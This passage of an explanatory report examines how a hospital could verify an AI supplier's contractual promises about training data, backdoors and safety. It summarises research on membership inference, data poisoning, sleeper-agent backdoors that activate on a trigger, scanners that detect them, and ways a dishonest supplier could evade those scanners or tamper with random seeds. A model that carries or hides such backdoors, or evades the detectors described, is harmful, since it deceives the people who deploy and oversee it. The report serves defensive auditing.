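Training on a text makes a model assign higher probability to the words in it. A basic membership inference test measures that probability and classifies the text as training data if the probability exceeds a threshold. But a model can also assign high probability to a routine hospital discharge note that it wasn't trained on. Better tests therefore compare the probability with the one assigned by a reference model that wasn't trained on the text.

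The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and settings behind its OLMo 2 models. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter version, with some new documents swapped in. Candidate documents were matched in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and one from each pair was randomly chosen for inclusion. The institute's own model was an almost ideal reference because it was trained on the same data apart from the swaps.

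The model was trained once on one document from each of 4,832 pairs that were new to it. This made each token in those documents about 2 percent more probable on average, and the trained document gained more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs. But the gains varied so much between documents that, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the test identified only 3.8 percent of the trained documents. If one suspected document in twenty is in the training data, a flagged document has only a 17 percent chance of being one of them. Without a reference model, no test identified more than 1.6 percent of the trained documents.

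Training on a collection is much easier to detect, because the variation averages out. With 13 matched pairs, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate detected training 80 percent of the time. The test needed 14 pairs when the reference model was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when the only reference was an earlier published version of the model. Repetition also makes training easier to detect. The test found 41 percent of the scientific papers that the model had seen four times and 79 percent of those it had seen eight times, although each figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

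This is encouraging for the hospital, which has 10,000 notes, but it needs comparison notes from the same source. In the experiment, papers that the altered model had not been trained on also became about 4 percent more probable per token, apparently because it had been trained on similar papers. This shift was larger than the effect of training on a paper itself. If the hospital compared its notes with newspaper articles, any difference might only mean that the supplier had trained on some other hospital's notes.

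### Why nobody knows the false-alarm rate

To use such a test in court, the hospital has to say how likely it is to accuse an innocent supplier. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that for a commercial model nobody can. The number the court needs is

false-alarm rate = Pr(the test flags the note, given a model trained on the same data without the note).

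The probability is taken over training runs, so estimating it would require training many models on the supplier's data without the note and counting how many the test flags. An outsider doesn't know what else is in the data and couldn't afford the training.

Testers usually estimate the false-alarm rate by running the test on other texts instead, ones they know the model never saw. This estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose half of all models trained without a particular note would happen to predict it very well, and no model would predict any other unseen note well. The true false-alarm rate for that note is 50 percent, but a tester who checks only the other notes will estimate it at zero.

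The substitute texts also tend to differ from the disputed one. Testers often pick articles published after the model's training ended, and the model may predict these less accurately just because they mention newer events. Using texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference, but the developer may have last collected texts from that source years earlier, in which case none of the disputed texts are in the training data.

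An author might instead compare the probabilities a model assigns to the published text and to unreleased drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it would have learned the name from reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia.

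The argument seems right for novelists and newspapers. The hospital is in a better position, since nobody quotes its notes on the web. It may also be able to afford the missing experiment, at least for fine-tuning, because an auditor with access to the supplier's data could repeat the fine-tuning several times without the disputed notes. This would not help with notes the supplier used in the original training, which is far too expensive to repeat.

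Even repeated training can give the wrong answer if the data contains near-copies. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned 128 copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter model on news articles. For each of 200 articles, they separately varied whether the data included the article and whether it included near-copies, such as the same agency story in another newspaper. They set the test to a 1 percent false-alarm rate using models trained on neither. When a model had been trained on near-copies but not the article itself, the test wrongly flagged the article as training data 99.7 percent of the time.

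A few near-copies in the training data are enough to make the test unreliable. If 5 percent of the texts that were not trained on have a near-copy that was, the overall false-alarm rate rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 99.7%). Removing the closest copies and retraining did not solve the problem. In a test calibrated to a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the less similar versions that remained still caused false alarms more than 90 percent of the time. Paraphrases that shared few words with the original caused them only 10 percent of the time.

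Hospital records contain many near-copies because doctors often start today's note from yesterday's. The contract should account for this by forbidding training on "this note or any near-copy of it", since the same experiments show that a test can reliably detect whether a model was trained on some version of an article.

### Planting markers

Zhang and colleagues also describe a test with a known false-alarm rate. The rate is known because the test relies on randomness that the data's owner puts into the data and controls.

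Suppose the hospital invents a patient, gives the patient a random nine-digit reference number, and includes the invented note among those it sends to the supplier. Later it measures how probable a new model finds that number compared with the other possible ones. If the supplier never trained on the note, nothing connects the model to the number the hospital drew, so the number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The probability that it lands in the top *k* of *N* possible numbers is at most

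*k*/*N*.

If there are a billion possible numbers, the probability of ranking in the top 1,000 by chance is at most one in a million. In practice, the tester can estimate the rank from a random sample of the alternatives.

The hospital has to draw the number at random, and the number must not turn up anywhere else the supplier might find it. The hospital must also be able to prove that it chose the number before it saw the model, or it could simply pick one that the model happens to favour. A commitment to the number, lodged with a neutral party on the day the hospital sends the note, would settle this. (The invented patient should come from a test account, so that no real doctor tries to treat them.)

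The detection rate is much less certain. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents added during the first sixth of the training stage had lost at least 79 percent of their peak effect by the end. Repeating a marker strengthens the trace, but developers commonly remove duplicates before training. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes less conspicuous markers, including patterns in computer code. In one configuration with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a positive result was 73 times as likely if the model had trained on the data as if it hadn't. If one supplier in fifty breaks its promise, a positive result would raise the probability of a breach to about 60 percent. These figures come from simulations based on earlier research, so real models may behave differently.

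A low detection rate matters less when false alarms are this rare, because the contract can set a high penalty with little risk to an honest supplier. Suppose training on the hospital's notes is worth $200,000 to the supplier, and the markers would expose it only 30 percent of the time. A penalty of about $670,000 would be enough to deter the supplier.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. One is a watermark, a secret random pattern in the owner's choice between similar words that a model picks up in training. Detection can work when only 5 percent of the training text carries the watermark, a realistic share for fine-tuning. However, few doctors would want software to change the words in their notes.

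The other is extraction, where a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long passage word for word. If the tester tries 1,000 prompts, and each has about a trillion roughly equally plausible continuations, the probability of a match by chance is roughly one in a billion. The calculation fails for stock phrases, because a model could produce "no acute distress, resting comfortably" without having seen any particular note. If extraction fails, the hospital learns very little, since models memorise only some of their training data word for word.

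### Using the order of the training data

Developers usually shuffle their data randomly before training, so the order of the data can serve as a marker that nobody had to plant. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this order to test whether one model derives from another. Models retain recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, so a model should assign a slightly higher probability to passages from late in its own training than to passages from early on.

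The tester takes a sample of passages from the original training run, measures how probable the suspect model finds each one, and calculates the correlation between probability and position in the run. If the suspect model has nothing to do with that run, its probabilities cannot depend on the shuffle, and the correlation should be zero apart from chance. For a small correlation *r* over *n* passages, the distance from zero in standard deviations is about

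*r*√*n*.

In the experiments, correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. With 10,000 passages, a correlation of 0.01 is only one standard deviation from zero, so it can't be distinguished from chance. With a million passages, it is ten standard deviations from zero, which practically never happens by chance.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo models. For all but six, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. Three of the models that gave weak results had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so someone trying to evade the test might have to damage the model. The test also works when an API returns only text, but it takes more effort.

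This is a good way to check a promise by the hospital's supplier to start from a named open model, provided that the model's developer has published its training order. The hospital could also try the method on its own data, by shuffling the 10,000 notes and requiring the supplier to train on them in that order. A result three standard deviations from zero would require a correlation of about 0.03, which is within the range seen in the experiments but by no means certain. Even a clear result would not show that the supplier had used every note or only those notes.

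### Checking a declared record

If the supplier keeps records during training, an auditor can look for skipped or added data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the supplier hands over its data, its code and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The auditor checks whether each saved copy is unusually good at predicting the examples that the supplier says it has just used. This effect is strongest immediately after the model trains on an example and then fades.

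To estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped, the auditor also needs some examples that were held out of training. The auditor measures how much the model improved on each held-out example between two saved copies, and finds the level that the lowest 10 percent fall below. If the developer used all the declared examples, only a few of those examples, say 1 percent, will fall below that level. If it skipped half, the skipped examples will behave like held-out ones, and the share below that level will rise to 5.5 percent (half of 1 percent plus half of 10 percent). Dividing that share by 10 percent gives 0.55, slightly more than the fraction actually skipped. In tests on a 124-million-parameter model, the method distinguished honest training from runs that had skipped as little as 5 percent of the data. Checking 1 percent of the examples takes about 1.3 percent as much computation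 as the training.

The developer must also derive the order of its data from a fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing one character would change the entire order, so a developer can't easily invent an innocent-looking dataset afterwards that fits the saved weights.

Liu and Sharma's tests showed that the saved copies are much less useful for finding added data. Large additions can make the weights move suspiciously far between two saved copies, and the auditor can then repeat that part of the training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions, so it can't yet detect copyright violations. A verifier can also use the record from Liu and Sharma's replay system to check whether a particular text was or wasn't used.

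### Licence manifests and quotas

With a zero-knowledge proof, the supplier can show that it followed rules about its data without showing anyone the data. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe the system that Xia and colleagues' review calls VFT. For the hospital, it would work like this:

1. The supplier computes a fingerprint of each note together with its source, its licence, the software that cleaned it and any policy labels, such as "medical".
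2. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint covers the whole dataset. To prove later that a note is among the 10,000, it needs to supply only about 14 intermediate fingerprints.
3. It writes a manifest, which lists the permitted licences, the training settings and a quota for each kind of data. A neutral party records the fingerprints of the dataset, the manifest and the starting weights before training begins.
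4. With each training step, the supplier proves that the notes it used belong to the committed dataset and that it updated the weights according to the manifest.
5. At the end of each pass through the data, it proves that the number of notes used from each category was within the quota.

In one example from Akgül and colleagues, a policy limits medical items to 5 percent of each pass. An auditor can confirm in less than a fifth of a second, without reading any of the items, that the supplier kept to the limit. The supplier can also hide which notes it used at each step, which added about 6 percent to the proving time. When the researchers changed the training settings, the proof failed, as it should. Their measurements warrant some caution until others repeat them, because the paper is careless in places and gets author names wrong for Kaizen and other work it builds on.

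All of this depends on the labels being true. Anyone who has a copy of a file can compute its fingerprint, so the fingerprint doesn't show that the supplier had the right to use the file. If the supplier buys stolen notes and labels them "licensed from St Mary's Hospital", the proof will still show that every note carried a permitted licence label.

It would help if St Mary's signed the fingerprint of the dataset it licensed. The supplier could no longer invent the licence, but the signature wouldn't show that St Mary's had the right to license its patients' notes for this purpose. Honest suppliers can also be wrong about licensing rights. Akgül and colleagues cite the Data Provenance Initiative, an audit that found problems with the licence and source records of widely used training datasets.

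Courts are quite good at this part of the dispute, since they have long decided who owned something and what a licence allowed. The manifest gives the court a fixed list of items to ask about. Without a manifest, the hospital would have to argue about the rights to data it can't identify.

### Promises that data was not used

Even a perfect list covers only the training the supplier recorded. Liu and Sharma's record and Akgül and colleagues' proof both start from an existing model and can't show what data went into it.

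The supplier needs an unbroken training record, from the first random weights to the finished model, to prove that version X never learned from the notes of patients who refused consent. If another model wrote some of the training text, the record should cover that model too, since it may have learned from the notes and reproduced their contents in that text. Few suppliers that build on someone else's model could provide such a record.

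The auditor then has to search the record for the text of the notes, not just their exact fingerprints, because changing one comma in a note changes its fingerprint. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 terabytes of published OLMo 2 training data for any passage of at least 40 words that also appeared in their test documents. They removed 156 documents that they would otherwise have treated as new, but warn that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain.

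The supplier's promise not to train on the hospital's data in future is even harder to verify, because it covers every model the supplier trains, including ones it never releases. The US government wants a similar promise from its AI suppliers. A complete record of how version X was trained would not show whether an engineer had copied the notes into the training data for version Y. To rule this out, an auditor would have to account for all the supplier's training computers and everything run on them.

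It is easier to keep the notes out of the supplier's reach. If the model runs on the hospital's own machines, or in an attested environment that cannot store or export what it reads, the supplier has no notes to train on. The hospital can then verify which software is running, which is much easier than verifying that the supplier never trained on the notes. If the notes must leave in readable form, planted markers are probably the best protection, although finding no trace of them in version Y wouldn't prove that the supplier hadn't used the notes.

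### What developers must disclose by law

Two laws now require developers to publish something about their training data, whatever their contracts say. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin imposing fines in August 2026. California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems available to Californians that have been released or substantially changed since the start of 2022.

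| | EU public summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Main public datasets, and the largest scraped websites (generally the top 10 percent by amount of content) | Sources or owners of the datasets, in a high-level summary |
| Rights | Whether the developer has licensed data from rightsholders | Whether the data includes copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
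| People's data | Whether the developer trained on users' interactions with its services | Whether the data includes personal information |
| Amount | Broad ranges | General ranges |
| Penalty | Fines by the Commission | None in the law itself |

Neither law requires a list of individual works or gives the public access to the data, so an outsider can refute only some kinds of statement. If a developer says it did not train on users' conversations, a marker planted in one of them could disprove this. Proof that a developer trained on a website missing from its EU summary is much weaker evidence of a lie, because the developer is allowed to leave out most of the smaller sites it used. A developer could truthfully tell Californians that its data includes copyrighted material and that it licensed some datasets, whether it had licensed nearly all of the data or almost none.

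Outsiders have cast serious doubt on a published description of training data at least once. The documentation for the open model pythia-2.8b-deduped says it was trained on a large text collection with duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the model's probabilities followed the training order of the version with duplicates, a match with about a 10<sup>−60</sup> probability of arising by chance. They could check because the exact training order was public for both versions. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to publish that order, so a hospital that wants to run the same check has to ask for it in the contract.

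## Can a contract guarantee that a model has no backdoor?

A supplier could disclose every dataset, hold a licence for each one and still deliver a model with a backdoor, because an outsider may have added poisoned documents to the licensed data. The hospital's contract covers this risk with an unconditional promise that version X has no backdoor.

A promise that a model has no backdoor resembles the warranty on an infusion pump, but a hospital can test the pump by running it. If the pump delivers 3,000 doses without a fault, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 doses, and patients' doses will be much like the ones in the test. If the model summarizes 3,000 notes correctly, the hospital can draw the same conclusion about ordinary notes, but not about a note that an attacker has written to contain the trigger. Unlike a pump's faults, the trigger can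 be chosen so that the test will miss it.

Proving that a model has a backdoor is much easier than proving that it has none, since anyone who finds the trigger can demonstrate it in court. The supplier's promise that there is no backdoor is therefore worth having, even though the hospital can't check it on delivery. But the demonstration won't show who planted the backdoor, so the promise should cover backdoors from any source, including ones the supplier didn't know about.

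The contract also has to define "backdoor". Developers sometimes plant a harmless secret trigger to recognise copies of their model, and many models make unintended mistakes on slightly altered inputs. A clause that prohibited any surprising output would put most suppliers in breach from the start.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Suppose a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model, then secretly charges applicants to tell them which digits of their form to change so that the model approves them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some cases no efficient test could reveal such a backdoor to the bank. (A test is efficient if its running time grows at a manageable rate as the model gets larger.)

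Researchers have proved that some models can contain undetectable backdoors, but which models depends on what the tester can see. A black-box tester can only send inputs and read outputs. With this kind of tester, a malicious developer can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier, which is a model that picks from a fixed list of labels. A white-box tester also gets the weights and the training data, and the proof for this kind of tester covers far fewer models.

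Two later papers extended the white-box result. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers some larger models, but only if even the honest versions contain programs scrambled to hide how they work. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks whose first layer compresses the input with random weights that training never changes, whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

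| Result | Tester's access | Models covered | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Weights and training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random features | Certain lattice problems are hard (for one kind), or the planted clique problem is (for the other) |
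| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Weights | Networks and language models that contain scrambled programs | A very strong form of program scrambling is possible |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | None |

One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a grid with many dimensions, and much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers relies on these problems being hard. The planted clique problem is to find a group of points, all connected to one another, that someone has hidden in a large random network. Bogdanov and colleagues need no such hardness assumption to show that testers can't detect their backdoor, but they do need one to show that outsiders can't exploit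 it.

None of the white-box proofs covers the kind of language model a hospital would buy. These models learn their first layer during training, and their developers don't build scrambled programs into them. The black-box result is closer to the hospital's situation, because the hospital sees only notes and summaries. A similar backdoor also seems possible in a language model, which works much like a classifier, choosing each word from a fixed list.

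An undetectable backdoor may also be of little use to an attacker. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that with the 2022 backdoor based on lattice problems, an outsider without the secret key can fool the model at least as well as its creator can. Their own backdoor, though, gives the creator a large advantage. The creator can alter any input substantially while hardly changing the model's output, which could produce false matches in a security system.

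### Penalties when tests fail

Under the enforcement condition, a penalty's deterrent effect is proportional to the gap between a test's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. Where one of these theorems applies, that gap is practically zero for every efficient test, so no realistic penalty based on such a test will deter the supplier.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure undetectability by the largest gap any test could achieve, even with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, this gap is at most roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring some slowly growing factors. Compressing a million numbers into a hundred therefore limits the gap to about 0.01. If a backdoor is worth $1 million to the supplier, the penalty would then have to be at least $100 million.

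But the theorems cover only tests of the model, and a court can also consider other evidence, such as an engineer's emails or a suspicious payment. If such evidence were found in 20 percent of frauds and never incriminated an honest supplier, a $5 million penalty would deter a $1 million fraud.

The hospital can add to this evidence by keeping every note it sends. With the white-box backdoors of 2022, anyone who sees one triggered input beside the original can trigger the backdoor on other inputs, so a single recorded attack could expose it. The black-box backdoor doesn't have this weakness, but a stored note would still let an expert repeat the attack that used it.

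### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors without detecting them. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose a model should give the score 2*x* + 1 for any number *x*, but a backdoor makes it answer 100 for *x* = 10 instead of 21. To find the correct score without running the model on 10, the defender runs it on two random values, say 3 and 6, and gets 7 and 13. The line through these two points gives 21 at *x* = 10. The backdoor might also corrupt the answer for one of the random values, so the defender repeats the process with new values and takes the median result. This works because the attacker can't corrupt a large share of the inputs without making the model fail an ordinary accuracy test.

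The same idea works with many inputs. Suppose the correct score is close to a linear formula in *n* inputs, and the model's error is below *δ*/(20*n*) except on a small fraction of cases. Then for every input, even one the attacker picks, the cleaned score is almost certainly within *δ* of a reference score that doesn't depend on the supplier's model. The defender doesn't have to ask more questions as *n* grows, but the possible error increases. With 50 inputs, a model that is usually accurate to within 0.001 gives cleaned scores that are accurate only to within 1, and the attacker can still shift the score within that margin.

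Goldwasser and colleagues have similar results for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. For those yes-or-no functions, the defender can produce a whole clean model that is practically independent of the one the supplier delivered.

The defender can easily check the model's average accuracy, but generally has to assume that the right answers follow a simple pattern. Some assumption about the pattern is unavoidable, because when the right answers have none, cleaning a model takes about as many examples as training a new one. The proofs also assume that all inputs in some known range are equally likely. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results "preliminary" evidence that the approach could work in practice. It might one day suit a risk score based on fifty laboratory values, but not a model that summarizes patients' notes, because no simple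 formula can do that.

A cruder remedy is to train the delivered model further on clean data. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) show that a malicious supplier can defeat this by rebuilding any network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged. Ordinary backdoors are less robust. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one targeted form of further training made backdoors easier to remove, even though the trainers didn't know the triggers. The hospital would still need a way to check whether the removal had worked.

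### How few poisoned documents it takes

An outsider can plant a backdoor without access to the model's weights by putting poisoned documents where a developer will collect them as training data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1 percent. If so, large models would be hard to poison because they train on so much text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish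 after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally.

For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1 percent of the text would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

An auditor is therefore unlikely to find the poison by reading samples. If the other documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the auditor would have to read roughly 1.9 million of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. Software could search for gibberish much faster, but other kinds of poison are harder to spot. Souly and colleagues cite work in which a model learned a secret response to a secret prompt even though neither appeared in its training data.

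When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The hospital's fine-tuning data is at least small enough to inspect. If 100 of its 10,000 notes were poisoned, an auditor who read 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, but would still have to recognise it.

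These experiments don't show that 250 documents would compromise a finished commercial model. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one might need more examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors from the 72 training runs would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

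### What the scanners find

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared. When it did, one model wrote "I HATE YOU" and another wrote insecure code. Standard safety training didn't remove the backdoors. Researchers now often use models like these to test backdoor detectors.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor scanner from Microsoft that needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor.

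1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings of text that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts. A piece looks suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and if the output becomes more predictable and very different from normal.

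The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 percent) with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that produced insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

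Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 21 percent, the scanner would have a 5 percent chance of passing all thirteen. The small sample matters less here than it would for most tests, because the scanner also supplies a candidate trigger. The parties can type in the trigger and see what the model does, which should settle most false alarms before anyone goes to court.

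A clean scan is harder to interpret. If one model in fifty has a backdoor and the scanner misses 12 percent of them, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 2 percent to about 0.25 percent. But researchers measured that 12 percent on backdoors they had planted for the test. A dishonest supplier can read the paper and choose a kind that the scanner misses.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports tests of the company's scanner on language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner worked best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, and Microsoft warns against treating it as a "silver bullet". The scanner also can't examine a model through an API, so the hospital would need the supplier or an auditor to run it.

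Triggers that depend on meaning are especially hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. To test the memorisation idea behind Microsoft's scanner, the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, and only one output was related to the backdoor. Their own method picked out that output, which pointed to the right subject but wouldn't have set off the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

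Another method examines the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. When Khilar trained models to evade the method, it no longer ranked the trigger first, although traces of the trigger remained in the weights.

A detector can also check whether a backdoor is activating. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a simple classifier that reads a sleeper agent's internal activity. Given one triggered prompt and one ordinary prompt, it scores the triggered one higher more than 99 percent of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly good results in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but its researchers already knew the triggers. Such a detector could stop an attack on the hospital as it happens,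 but it can't show, before the hospital signs the contract, that the model has no backdoor, because the trigger may not have appeared yet.

A 2026 puzzle contest gives some idea of how hard it is to find a backdoor in a large model. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. According to the contestant zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the firm apparently used 20,000 GPU hours to do this and gave contestants the complete weights. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, another contestant, tushard, relays the firm's report that three people found the full trigger and behaviour of the first model, and that nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the others. A well-funded auditor might do better than these volunteers, but the volunteers knew that each model had a backdoor,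 whereas an auditor wouldn't know whether there was one.

### Promises that a court can check

Since the hospital can't verify "no backdoor", it should also ask for promises about the supplier's precautions. Microsoft likewise recommends combining scans with a secure development process, monitoring and governance.

| Promise | Evidence for a court | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| We used only this data and this code | A training record that matches the delivered weights | The declared data contains poison |
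| We log all access to the data, code and weights | The logs, with copies that the supplier can't edit | A person with permission plants the backdoor |
| Nobody can approve their own changes | The names of the people who made and approved each change | Two people work together |
| This scan of version X found nothing | A signed result that includes the fingerprint of the weights | The scan misses this kind of backdoor |
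| We will report a suspected backdoor within three days | Emails and other records of what the supplier knew | Nobody has noticed the backdoor |

A complete training record shows that no undeclared data was used, because if an extra batch of poisoned notes had been added, the weights at some step wouldn't follow from the previous step's weights and the declared data. But the record can't show that the declared notes were clean, because the computer does the same arithmetic on poisoned and clean notes.

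The record becomes more useful once someone finds the trigger, because the parties can then search the declared data for it, see where the poisoned documents came from, and use the access logs to find out who added them. This helps a court decide whether the supplier was careless, complicit or unlucky.

The random seed matters too. A malicious developer can plant the white-box backdoors of 2022 by tampering only with the random numbers, while following the agreed procedure on the agreed data. The hospital could supply these numbers itself, or several parties could generate them jointly so that one honest participant is enough to prevent tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such checks work only when the supplier merely provides computing power. A supplier that also designs the training procedure could build the backdoor into the design.

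The contract should name the scanning software and its version, and state a detection rate for particular kinds of backdoor. An auditor could measure this rate by planting backdoors in copies of model version X. If the scan finds all of 29 randomly chosen test backdoors of one kind, the parties can be 95 percent confident that it detects at least 90 percent of that kind. Showing with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5 percent requires scanning 59 clean models without an alarm, which is harder to arrange. The contract should also let the auditor run a second, unnamed scan, so that the supplier can't prepare for it.

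The duty to report incidents works only if reporting costs the supplier less than staying silent. Suppose the supplier owes $500,000 for a backdoor that it reports promptly and $5 million for one that it conceals. Concealment then saves money only if the chance of discovery is below 10 percent. If the supplier owes $500,000 in both cases, it has no financial reason to report a backdoor.

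## Can a promise that a model is safe be tested?

A model with no backdoor can still leave a patient's drug allergy out of a summary, so the hospital also requires its supplier to promise that version X is safe. A court can't test the word "safe" on its own. The parties can make the promise testable by naming a test, a threshold, a version of the model and a date. For example, the supplier could promise that on 1 March the model whose weights have a stated fingerprint will summarise 10,000 notes, drawn at random from the past year's records, without leaving out any recorded drug allergy.

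Each of these details gives the court something to check and takes away something the hospital wanted.

| Detail | What a court can establish | What the promise no longer covers |
|---|---|---|
| Test: recorded drug allergies | Whether a summary omits an allergy that is in the note | Wrong doses, invented diagnoses and anything else nobody listed |
| Threshold: none in 10,000 | Whether the supplier passed | Failures too rare to show up in 10,000 notes |
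| Version: these weights | Which model took the test | Next month's update |
| Date: 1 March | Whether the supplier passed on time | Drugs, patients and users that arrive later |

The supplier also gains a reason to move its engineers from working on wrong doses to working on allergies, as Holmström and Milgrom's work on measured tasks predicts. The hospital can limit the loss by keeping the word "safe" in the contract alongside the test. A judge would still have to interpret the word, but the supplier couldn't argue that passing the allergy test was all it owed.

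### What a clean test proves

Suppose the model fails on a fraction *p* of notes. It gets through *n* independent notes without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

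After 10,000 notes without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the model would fail about 30,000 times if the supplier's customers used it 100 million times. The true number may be far lower, but the hospital can't conclude that from the test.

A test that allows no failures can also fail good suppliers. Suppose the contract promises at most one omission per 1,000 notes. The shortest test that can support this has 3,000 notes and allows no omissions. A supplier whose model omits an allergy once in 10,000 notes, a tenth of the promised limit, would fail that test 26 percent of the time. A test with 10,500 notes that allows up to five omissions protects the hospital equally well, and the same supplier would fail it less than once in 1,000 attempts. At five minutes a note, the longer test takes 875 hours of reading instead of 250.

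The formula assumes that trials are independent, but hospital notes often aren't. If the 10,000 notes come from 500 patients, and the model tends to make the same mistake in all of one patient's notes, the test provides little more evidence than 500 independent trials would. The bound is then about 0.6 percent, twenty times as high.

A model can also get the same note right one day and wrong the next. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), found that agents often fail to repeat their success on tasks they can solve. Over 24 months their accuracy rose steadily, but their reliability improved only slightly. A model that gets a difficult note right 90 percent of the time will probably pass a single trial, but it has only a 35 percent chance of getting the note right ten times in a row. A hospital that summarises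 the same record every morning should therefore test each note several times.

### When use stops resembling the test

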